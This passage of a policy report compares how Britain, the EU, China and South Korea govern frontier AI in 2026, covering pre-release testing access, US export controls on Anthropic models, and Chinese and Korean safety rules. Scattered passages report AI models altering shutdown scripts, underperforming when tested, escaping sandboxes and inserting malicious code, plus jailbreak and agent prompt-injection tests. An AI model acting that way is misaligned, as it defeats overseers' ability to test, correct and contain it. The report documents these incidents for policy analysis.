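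Another proposal, described in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, concerns emergencies. Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, wanted regulations that could let a minister order the shutdown of a data center or of AI systems running in one. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, the power would apply when AI posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. In practice, it would work mainly on data centers in Britain. A model on servers in Virginia would keep running, though ministers could try to block British users from accessing it.

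Members of Parliament had a chance to address this dependence through a proposed clause requiring a government strategy on the risks of relying on foreign technology in important networks. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the House of Commons rejected the clause by 255 votes to 77. The vote took place on June 16, four days after the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's models.

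### How Britain plans for an AI catastrophe

The National Risk Register is the government's public guide to the emergencies that Britain should prepare for. Its 2023 edition listed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure that makes other dangers worse. It gave a pandemic and a failure of the electricity grid their own disaster scenarios, but did not give AI one.

In March 2026, Narayan answered a parliamentary question about how his department defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. He acknowledged that many experts take the possibility seriously and pointed to the institute's research (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Such research can give the government earlier warning but is not a plan for responding to an emergency.

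The institute's assessment became much starker in the autumn. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office published a letter to him from the AI Security Institute (2026), dated November 29. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's judgment that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute said it was "highly uncertain" about this, but it found no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

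Burnham responded by creating a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and seeking an international agreement that humans must keep control of AI. He also ordered a review of every department's cyber defenses after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that appeared to involve AI tools. A National Cyber Action Plan is due on December 9.

Most of these domestic measures address hacking, which is sensible because attacks are already happening and the same defenses would help against a rogue model. But they don't specify who would order British data centers offline if a model were copying itself between them, or how Britain would ask the US government to shut down a model running in the United States. The new cabinet committee would be a natural place to decide both.

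### Mythos and the June export controls

In April 2026 British testing worked much as its founders had hoped, giving the government its own evidence about an American model so that it didn't have to rely on the developer's description. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement over earlier models in multi-step simulated attacks. By April 15 ministers were using the finding in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which warned companies that AI could now do hacking work that used to take rare expertise.

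Anthropic's next models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. British testers had access to both before release, according to a House of Lords debate in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

Then a researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak in Fable 5 that might help someone carry out cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive passed the information to US officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. The controls also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company disabled both models for all customers.

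A ban on access by all foreign nationals includes British government scientists, so Anthropic could not lawfully have given British testers access without a license, whatever it had promised the institute.

The department eased the controls on June 26. In a letter to Anthropic, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a list of American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes public statements from Lutnick and the company, so these events are well documented, unlike much of what happened in September.

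The controls rested on an unsettled legal theory. Export law traditionally covers goods, software and technical knowledge that move to another country. When someone in London uses Mythos, the model's weights stay on a server, usually in the United States, and only questions and answers cross the border. Reddie explains that the government seems to have treated access as an export. It also used the concept of a "deemed export", under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it even if both parties are in California.

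If courts accepted that theory, a foreign institute would be receiving an export each time it sent questions to a model, so even the simplest cross-border test would need American permission. Reddie notes that it is still debatable whether existing law supports this reading.

The White House also got results without an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (June 25, 2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios described it as the government's first such request before a launch. OpenAI said publicly that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

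The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported in July that companies' lists of early partners would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied giving approvals and called participation voluntary. But Anthropic had just lost its two best models for more than two weeks, so other companies might not have felt free to refuse.

### The European Union's wait for Mythos

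The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, took much longer than Britain to get access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the agency access in late May, after European lobbying. Months of argument followed over the type and scope of access, and the June export controls complicated the talks. Foreign institutions' access remained uncertain even after the controls eased.

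On September 10, a European Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Anthropic had launched its successor, Mythos 5.1, on September 1. The spokesman confirmed that ENISA would not get the newer model.

The delay is weak evidence of how strong the AI Act is. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only on August 2, and there is no sign that it used them to get ENISA access to Mythos. ENISA negotiated for access, as Britain had, but it began later and had no comparable record of testing frontier models.

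### Withheld in September, restored in October

Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that British testers did not see before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that unnamed British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

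Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, later confirmed in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The letter, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, leaves open whether Anthropic made that choice alone or at the government's request. De Zoete also confirmed that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so Britain had not lost access to every American developer's models.

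The wider dispute became public on September 24, when Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. An unnamed senior US official defended the practice to Politico. Neither company replied to ITPro's request for confirmation, and British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

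On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. According to the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), this meant American developers could again share models with Britain before release without defying the administration. The next day Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not list the others, the Indian Express noted.

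Narayan described the talks with Washington as an effort to "retain" access, without admitting that Britain had lost it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, and the actual one could have been longer or shorter. Its effect would have depended on which models the companies were preparing to release.

Testing has continued since then. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, draws on pre-release tests of models including Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. Britain has therefore regained early access to the Mythos series after missing one version. Neither government has published an agreement that would prevent another interruption. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology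 had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### The case for testing at home first

The unnamed US official justified the policy to Politico by saying "they're American companies". The government followed the same policy with every new frontier model. The US government has the strongest claim to test these models first. It can order a company to fix a flaw, and it would face much of the blame if an American model caused a disaster. A model that can find thousands of software vulnerabilities may also reveal weaknesses in American networks, which officials would want to repair before showing the model to anyone else.

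The June episode also gave officials grounds to argue that companies could not always judge their own safeguards. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of putting "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the bypass was too limited to count as a true jailbreak. The company also said that other public models had similar weaknesses. If so, barring foreigners from Fable did little to keep the ability away from attackers.

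Each additional tester also adds a place where something can go wrong. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation run by the institute, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no actual harm but calls the incident serious. An American official could fairly ask whether foreign testers should handle such models until they improve their own security. But the same question applies in the United States, where companies lost control of agents in their own tests that summer.

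Britain's public reply was mild. The institute told ITPro that these risks "do not stop at national borders" and that it would keep working closely with the US government. The Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. Both had reason to be polite because they were asking for something they could not easily compel.

The better reply is that an American review could come first without excluding Britain, provided that British testers still had time before release. If the US government kept a model for the 30 days allowed under Trump's June order and the company launched it on day 31, Britain could test it only after release. British testers might still find dangers, but developers would find it harder to act on them. Running the two reviews at the same time would avoid the delay. If secrecy ruled that out, the developer could reserve the last ten days for the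 institute.

A second team can also catch what the first misses. American officials may concentrate on threats to American networks and be reluctant to publicize flaws in companies they see as national assets. Britain has its own commercial interests in AI, but it has less reason to protect an American developer's reputation.

### Access by promise and access by law

Britain and the EU have tried opposite approaches to the same problem. Britain asks for access and has often received it before release. The Commission can legally demand to evaluate a model on the European market, down to its weights, but has little experience of doing so. Their positions differ most when someone says no:

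| Situation | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A company refuses access on its own initiative | No penalty | The Commission can fine the company and restrict the model, if the Act covers it |
| The home government asks the company not to cooperate | The company can agree without breaking British law | A company that agrees risks a fine if its model is on the EU market |
| The home government legally forbids access | The test stops | The company faces conflicting orders; the EU can close its market but can't seize a model held abroad |
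| The company keeps the model in its home country | No test | The Act probably doesn't apply |

The EU's legal power matters most when a company's home government only makes a request. In September, a company had little to lose in Britain by complying with the White House. If the Commission had formally demanded access to a model on sale in Europe, the company would have had to weigh American displeasure against a large European fine. A formal demand could also help a company that wanted to cooperate, because it could tell Washington that European law left it no choice.

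An American export ban would be much harder to overcome. The AI Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, and a company could argue that it wasn't at fault for refusing the Commission because obeying would be a crime at home. The Commission could still keep the model off the European market, which would protect Europeans from some uses of it. But officials wouldn't learn what the model could do, and it could still attack a European network while running in the United States.

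The Mythos 5.1 case showed another limit to Europe's legal power. A model that no organization outside the United States can use isn't on the European market, so the Commission has little basis for demanding to see it. The models that most worry the US government are the most likely to be kept within the country, so Europe's power may be weakest over the models it most needs to examine.

Neither the British nor the EU approach can overcome a determined refusal by the home government. The EU can make that refusal expensive for the company, an advantage Britain lacks. Britain still got better results in 2026, with a finding on Mythos in April while ENISA was still waiting in August. This was probably due more to its experienced testers and close relationship with Washington than to the absence of a law. A British statute modeled on the EU's power could keep the voluntary arrangements in place,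 and it would give companies a reason to continue them when the White House objected.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute reduce its dependence on early access by helping to set standards for British testing firms and studying how one country could verify another's claims about AI. That work would remain useful if Washington cut off access again, but it could not replace examining a new model before release. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Those that accept will get skilled help, but for American models they too will depend on Washington giving British testers access.

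## China

China, unlike the EU or any American state, requires a company to complete a government procedure before it offers a chatbot to the public. The procedure mostly concerns content, personal data and the sources of training data. China's most detailed official texts on catastrophic risk, some of which mention threats to human survival, are legally non-binding guidance.

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. Testers in London or Washington can download and examine these models without anyone's permission, which they cannot do with Anthropic's models.

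The main Chinese documents differ greatly in legal force:

| Document | Status on December 6, 2026 | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | National law, in force since January 1, 2026 | Tells the state to monitor and assess AI risks |
| Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | Binding rules from seven departments, in force since August 2023 | Security assessment and filing before public release |
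| Guideline on AI ethics review | Trial rules from ten departments, issued in April 2026 | Expert review of some high-risk AI |
| Policy on AI agents | Policy from three departments, issued in May 2026 | General duties to prevent and stop loss of control |
| National standard on agent safety | In drafting, would be mandatory | Not yet settled |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance, issued in September 2026 | Broad coverage, including human survival |

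### Filing before release

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads work on a series of narrow rules. According to Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It's also keeping it in line*, rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022 and rules on synthetic voices and faces in early 2023. The Interim Measures followed in August 2023, and companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025.

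The Interim Measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilize people, as almost any popular chatbot could, the company must assess its security and then complete either a filing or a registration. According to *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* by AppInChina, a firm that helps companies enter the Chinese market, a company must file any model that it developed, fine-tuned or deployed itself. An app that just calls a model already on file needs only to be registered with a local office.

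Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, counted 796 filed services and 481 registered apps by the end of February 2026. AppInChina puts the totals at 988 and 598 by June 30. The difference is 192 filings in four months, about 48 a month, so officials are unlikely to spend weeks studying each model.

In their filings, developers disclose their risk management system, technical documentation, arrangements for human oversight, content moderation, and assessments of robustness and cybersecurity, according to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Chinese regulators can also inspect training data and algorithms, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. California's SB 53 does not give state officials the power to make these inspections.

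The tests follow standards from TC260, a national cybersecurity committee guided by the CAC. TC260's 2024 *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists more than 30 risks. Some are also concerns in other countries, such as bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. Others concern how a chatbot answers questions about China's political system and history. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must pass.

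A test like this may catch a chatbot that gives out bomb recipes, because those are illegal content, but it doesn't measure weapons uplift, which is how much the model could improve someone's ability to build a weapon if its refusals were removed.

The authorities do hold products back. In 2023, companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished the Interim Measures, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Local regulators have since acted against services that never filed. But the procedure applies only when a company serves the public, so a model that a company uses only for its own research seems to fall outside it, as it probably does under the EU's AI Act. Zhao adds that merely publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as a public service.

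### No clear duty to test for weapons or loss of control

Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law brought AI into national law for the first time. The new Article 20 directs the state to improve ethical norms for AI and to strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision, according to Chambers. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* calls it a general clause that may prepare for further rules. The article gives ministries a legal basis for demanding tests for catastrophic risk but doesn't itself require companies to run them.

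The guideline on ethics review comes closer to covering existential risk. According to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, organizations working on AI must set up internal ethics committees. Government departments organize a compulsory expert review of high-risk work, which includes systems that can influence public opinion, affect human emotions or make autonomous decisions where safety is critical. An agent that controls part of a power grid would probably qualify, but a general-purpose model that is good at virology might not, because the categories describe uses and effects more than dangerous knowledge.

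In May 2026, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to CNA, developers must improve their ability to discover, interrupt, block and recover from agents' improper behavior, and users should keep the final decision. Without a test or a pass mark, officials would find it hard to show that a developer had not improved enough.

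The mandatory standard on agent safety could supply both. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told CNA that it would be the first of its kind in the world. Until the standard takes effect, no binding Chinese rule appears to require developers to test frontier models for weapons uplift or loss of control. None appears to require them to publish a safety framework or give an independent evaluator a continuing right of access.

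### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260 has revised its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, and the passages on loss of control have become more concrete each time. According to CNA, the first version did not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, in September 2025, added that such behavior might follow a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. An expert commentary on the CAC's website linked that principle to threats to human survival. The Carnegie Endowment described version 2.0 as a comprehensive account of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

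TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) records incidents of some behavior that earlier versions had presented as speculation. It describes models that altered shutdown scripts to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they recognized a test, and broke out of isolated environments into real systems. It warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its speed and direction may escape human control. Its principles call for timely action against risks to human survival, research into shared rules on catastrophic risk, and human control of AI at all times.

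These passages cover existential risk more directly than SB 53 or the EU's Code of Practice, but they appear alongside many other concerns. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a column in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, points out that the list also includes ideological security, cultural diversity and foreign export controls on chips. The column also describes a five-level scale for grading risks and an appendix on managing agents, which gives each agent its own identity and minimal permissions and requires a human to approve dangerous operations.

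Wen Yuheng, a law professor, told state television that the framework is not mandatory but serves as a yardstick regulators can use to assess companies (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). A company that expects to file with the same regulator again has a reason to take it seriously. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly updates also keep the CAC influential without new legislation.

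Version 3.0 is ambitious about outside checks, but third-party verification still seems to be mostly a plan. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, of a state cyberspace research institute, described a system that combines companies' self-assessment, third-party verification, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, CAC official Wang Zhiwei said that China urgently needed regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components and to measure the strength of safeguards, which suggests that such testing is not yet in place.

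### Chinese testers

The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's closest counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its creation a pivotal moment but predicts substantial challenges at home. The association is made up of experts and has no known power to demand a model from a developer. Geopolitechs expects the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China has promoted, to replace it in practice as China's main representative on AI safety abroad.

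Concordia AI tests frontier models independently and publishes the results. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*). A group based partly in Beijing can therefore publish unwelcome findings about frontier models, but it cannot make anyone act on them.

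State-affiliated researchers also test AI models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarizes a major think tank's evaluation of coding models, which found that most had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of highly general AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. That ranking predates the escapes of 2026 and the warnings in version 3.0, so it may no longer reflect official thinking.

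Developers have taken some voluntary steps. Concordia AI's briefings from autumn 2026 report a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's methods for stopping agents from gaming their training, a staged release of GLM-5.3, and limits on the use of Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks. A company could drop any of these measures without breaking a disclosure law like California's.

### Planning for an emergency

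China added AI safety to its national emergency plan when the government revised it in early 2025, which puts the plan ahead of the British risk register. But a mention in a general plan doesn't settle who would act. Version 3.0 calls for China to build AI monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, which suggests they are incomplete. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* also covers a technical standard on responding to AI emergencies.

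Other countries might learn little about an AI emergency in China while it was happening. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium, thinks China's conduct during COVID-19 suggests that after a major AI incident it would close itself off and not share what had happened (Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*). She also thinks only such an incident could turn Beijing against open weights.

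### Promised laws and stronger warnings

Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reported that in May 2026 a vice minister of justice listed comprehensive AI legislation among the year's priorities. On November 3, Wang Ruomeng, a senior official at the planning agency, went further, saying that the agency was speeding up legislation and would set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, from development to operation. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* adds that the plans cover data, computing power and algorithms, with transition periods and regulatory sandboxes to ease the burden on companies. Developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

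Standards that cover development could close the gap for models that never reach the public. But Wang announced only an intention, and China still has no comprehensive AI law or published timetable for one. The agency also wants AI to spread quickly. According to Mint, the government's "AI Plus" program targets more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030 for devices and agents with new-generation AI.

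Later in November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at Carnegie, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay creates no duties, but officials read the journal for the party's line and can now raise the subject more safely.

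Chinese officials have been much less receptive when the warning comes from American companies. In September, after Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing frontier development, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of "fearmongering". The next day he called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The two statements are compatible because Anthropic had paired its proposal with measures to preserve the American lead, including blocking chip sales to China. Beijing could therefore agree that AI is dangerous and still reject Anthropic's plan. Schaefer interprets the official position similarly.

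### What foreign law can reach

A foreign authority would need Beijing's consent to audit a developer in China. Disputes over financial audits of Chinese companies show how long that consent can take.

China may soon add a legal obstacle. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on advanced AI, including model weights, source code and key training checkpoints. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would qualify if it met any one of three tests:

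- Its training used at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights.
- It ranks in the world's top 10 on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds the condition that the company trained the model on "important data", a legal category for data whose leak could harm national security or public safety. The licensing rules were only a draft, but companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately.

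Under the draft controls, sending a London auditor the weights of an unpublished Chinese model with 3 trillion parameters would probably require a license. If the auditor worked on the developer's computers in Beijing, it is less clear that anything would have left the country. The commerce ministry said the controls would help keep AI under human control, an aim that an outside audit would also serve.

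EU and American state laws can apply to a Chinese developer if its model was trained with enough compute. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs for Chinese models used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of the American states'. The EU can therefore presume that the largest Chinese models pose systemic risk, and the Commission has already questioned some Chinese companies. As of October 20, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 FLOP, so the California, New York and Illinois laws probably didn't cover any of them.

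Those laws miss Chinese models partly because of how the models work. Many use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the model is active at any moment. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has, as its name indicates, 2.4 trillion parameters, of which about 95 billion are active at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, an assumed figure, the total would be:

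6 × (9.5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

With every parameter active, the same training would have taken about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the American threshold. A model trained with less compute can still pose risks. Mint reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, which also has more than 2 trillion parameters, came very close to the best American systems in independent tests. China's draft controls would cover such models based on their size or ranking, which are not criteria in the state laws.

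### Testing without permission

Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model privately. A tester can remove its refusals to see what it can do, examine its internal workings, and repeat an experiment thousands of times without the developer watching. Britain's institute has to negotiate for such access to a closed American model. Testers who already hold a copy of an open-weight model can keep using it even if the White House asks for access to be withdrawn.

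The draft export controls would exempt open-source technology already in the public domain and offer streamlined procedures, such as automatic licenses, for exports involving open-source AI, according to the Straits Times. Concordia AI concluded in October that the controls would not end the release of open-weight models. The planning agency also promised to keep encouraging open development through 2030.

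Open weights are more useful for capability tests than for audits. ChinaTalk notes that companies usually keep their training data, data preparation methods and training code private. A foreign tester also can't see a company's unreleased models, its security, or how its managers decided that a release was safe. Testing can start only after the company publishes the weights. TC260 warns that users can strip the safeguards from open models and that developers can't repair every copy. It is just as critical of closed models, because outsiders struggle to audit their safeguards.

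According to Schaefer's podcast, about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face build on Chinese ones. A flaw in one popular Chinese model could therefore spread to products in many countries. Their governments can test the model for the flaw themselves but may struggle to find everyone using it.

### What foreign tests have found

In September 2025, the American testing body, CAISI, published the most detailed government evaluation of Chinese models. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also planted hostile instructions in material that AI agents would read while doing a task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones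 to follow them.

Those differences are large, but they concern safeguards, which anyone running an open model can remove. The results are also more than a year old. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, so an evaluation by another organization would be useful, and the published weights make one possible.

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested newer models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. In August 2026, Kimi K3 bypassed the sandbox, or closed test environment, the institute was running it in, according to CNA. Moonshot did not respond to questions. The result suggests that Chinese models can evade controls, as American ones have, though one reported escape doesn't show how often this happens.

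China has no comparable way to examine the leading American models. Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting* cites a New York Times report that Anthropic refused to give Beijing access to its restricted model in April 2026. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. His officials face the same problem Britain faced that month, but they are much less likely to reach a friendly settlement.

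### Talks with Washington

The US and Chinese governments held a dialogue on AI in May 2024 but did not continue it. Mythos helped put safety back on the agenda before the leaders' summit in Beijing in May 2026 (ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*). When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled talks for November (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

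Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has named uncontrollable AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups as subjects for the talks. Zhao considers these, along with incident notification, the most practical subjects to start with. Both governments would want a warning if an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in the other country, and either could give one without revealing how the model works.

An incident channel still needs officials who can judge what to report. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize action, the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". The US CAISI can evaluate models but has no power to act on its findings. China's CAC has that power, but one of its officials says important tests are missing.

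Neither China nor the United States agreed to slow AI development, Lee (2026) observed in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. Xi said during the visit that humans must keep AI under control. Trump told reporters afterward that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up". American inspectors are therefore unlikely to gain access to Chinese laboratories, since Beijing would expect the same access in return.

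## South Korea, Japan and countries with lighter rules

South Korea and Japan passed national AI laws within six months of each other but enforce them very differently. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, imposes a binding safety duty for the largest models, with fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,300). Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, has no penalties. Neither act requires external testing of frontier models. Singapore, India and Canada have AI safety institutes but no comparable law, and Brazil's Senate has passed a bill that borrows from the EU's AI Act.

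### What South Korea's act requires

Most of the Korean act promotes the AI industry by supporting research, training data, startups and data centers. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* lists three areas that the act regulates. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and label its output. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI in ten fields, including nuclear power, medical care, hiring and lending, must manage risks and protect users. Companies must also meet a safety duty for the most powerful models.

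South Korea's rules on high-impact AI cover particular uses and have affected few companies so far. Seoul Shinmun reported that by September 2026 the science ministry had received only a little over ten requests to confirm whether a system counted as high-impact. An official said in January that a hiring tool falls outside the category if the personnel department makes the final decision.

The safety duty, in Article 32, is the part that bears on catastrophic risk. A company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, run a system for monitoring and responding to accidents, and send the results to the science minister. BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), a submission from a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, sets out three conditions that a model must meet before the duty applies:

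- Its developer trained it with at least 10^26 FLOP in total.
- It uses the most advanced AI technology.
- It risks broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety and basic rights.

The first condition matches the American states' threshold and is ten times the EU's. The other two are easier to dispute, because a company could accept that its model is large enough but deny that it poses such a risk.

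### Whether any model qualifies

When the act took effect, the government said no model in the world met the threshold. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung described the duty as preparation for the sudden arrival of superintelligence-level AI and wrote that no such system trained with about 10^26 FLOP existed yet.

On compute alone, that was probably wrong, since Epoch AI estimates that three models from 2025 exceeded the threshold. The ministry may have counted only figures that companies had confirmed, and few companies publish them. Companies have released many stronger models since January, so by December the government's position would be hard to defend unless it relied on the other two conditions.

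Korean developers are much further from the threshold. In July 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the president that the government was giving each company in its national model program 753 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to 서 (2026), in *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"⋯배경훈 "GPU 지원 있으면 미토스급 모델 개발*. If each chip performs 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40% of that capacity, reaching the threshold would take:

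10^26 ÷ (753 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about 4.7 years

Bae wanted about 10,000 chips, which would cut the time to roughly 130 days. The duty now falls almost entirely on American companies, but it would soon cover a Korean one if Bae got the chips.

Critics object to the threshold itself. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favors light regulation of technology, called compute thresholds blunt and argued for oversight based on how systems perform. The ministry set up a study group in March 2026, and BSA expects it to consider whether the threshold is still appropriate. The case for changing it is good, since some Chinese models come close to the American frontier with far less compute.

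### Catastrophe and basic rights

Legislators had the possibility of advanced AI escaping control in mind when they wrote Article 32, according to 경향신문's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*. But the three conditions in Article 32 do not mention extinction, weapons or loss of control, and they set no minimum number of deaths.

The duty is broader than California's in one respect. Because it mentions basic rights, it could cover a gradual loss of human control in which nobody dies. But a developer that assessed only biased answers and privacy leaks could argue that it had assessed risks to basic rights, and Article 32 does not clearly require it to analyze anything worse.

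In August 2026, the ministry was still consulting on a binding notice with detailed rules for carrying out the duty. Until such a notice takes effect, companies have only the act, its enforcement decree and non-binding guidelines. The draft defines risk as the possibility and severity of harm to life, physical safety or basic rights at any point in an AI system's life cycle. A reportable accident occurs when a failure or similar problem causes such harm or seriously endangers public safety.

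BSA complains that this could cover minor errors, because the Korean constitution protects many rights, including privacy, property and reputation. Companies might send the ministry many trivial reports, or assess fewer risks to have less to report. The group wants the rules to cover only cases of death, serious injury or major property damage.

The complaint is partly fair, but BSA's alternative would leave the same gap as the American state laws, which don't cover break-ins that injure nobody. The Korean draft would probably require a report if an agent copied patients' files, because privacy is a basic right. A better compromise would exempt small errors but still require a report when a model breaks into a computer system or escapes its developer's control.

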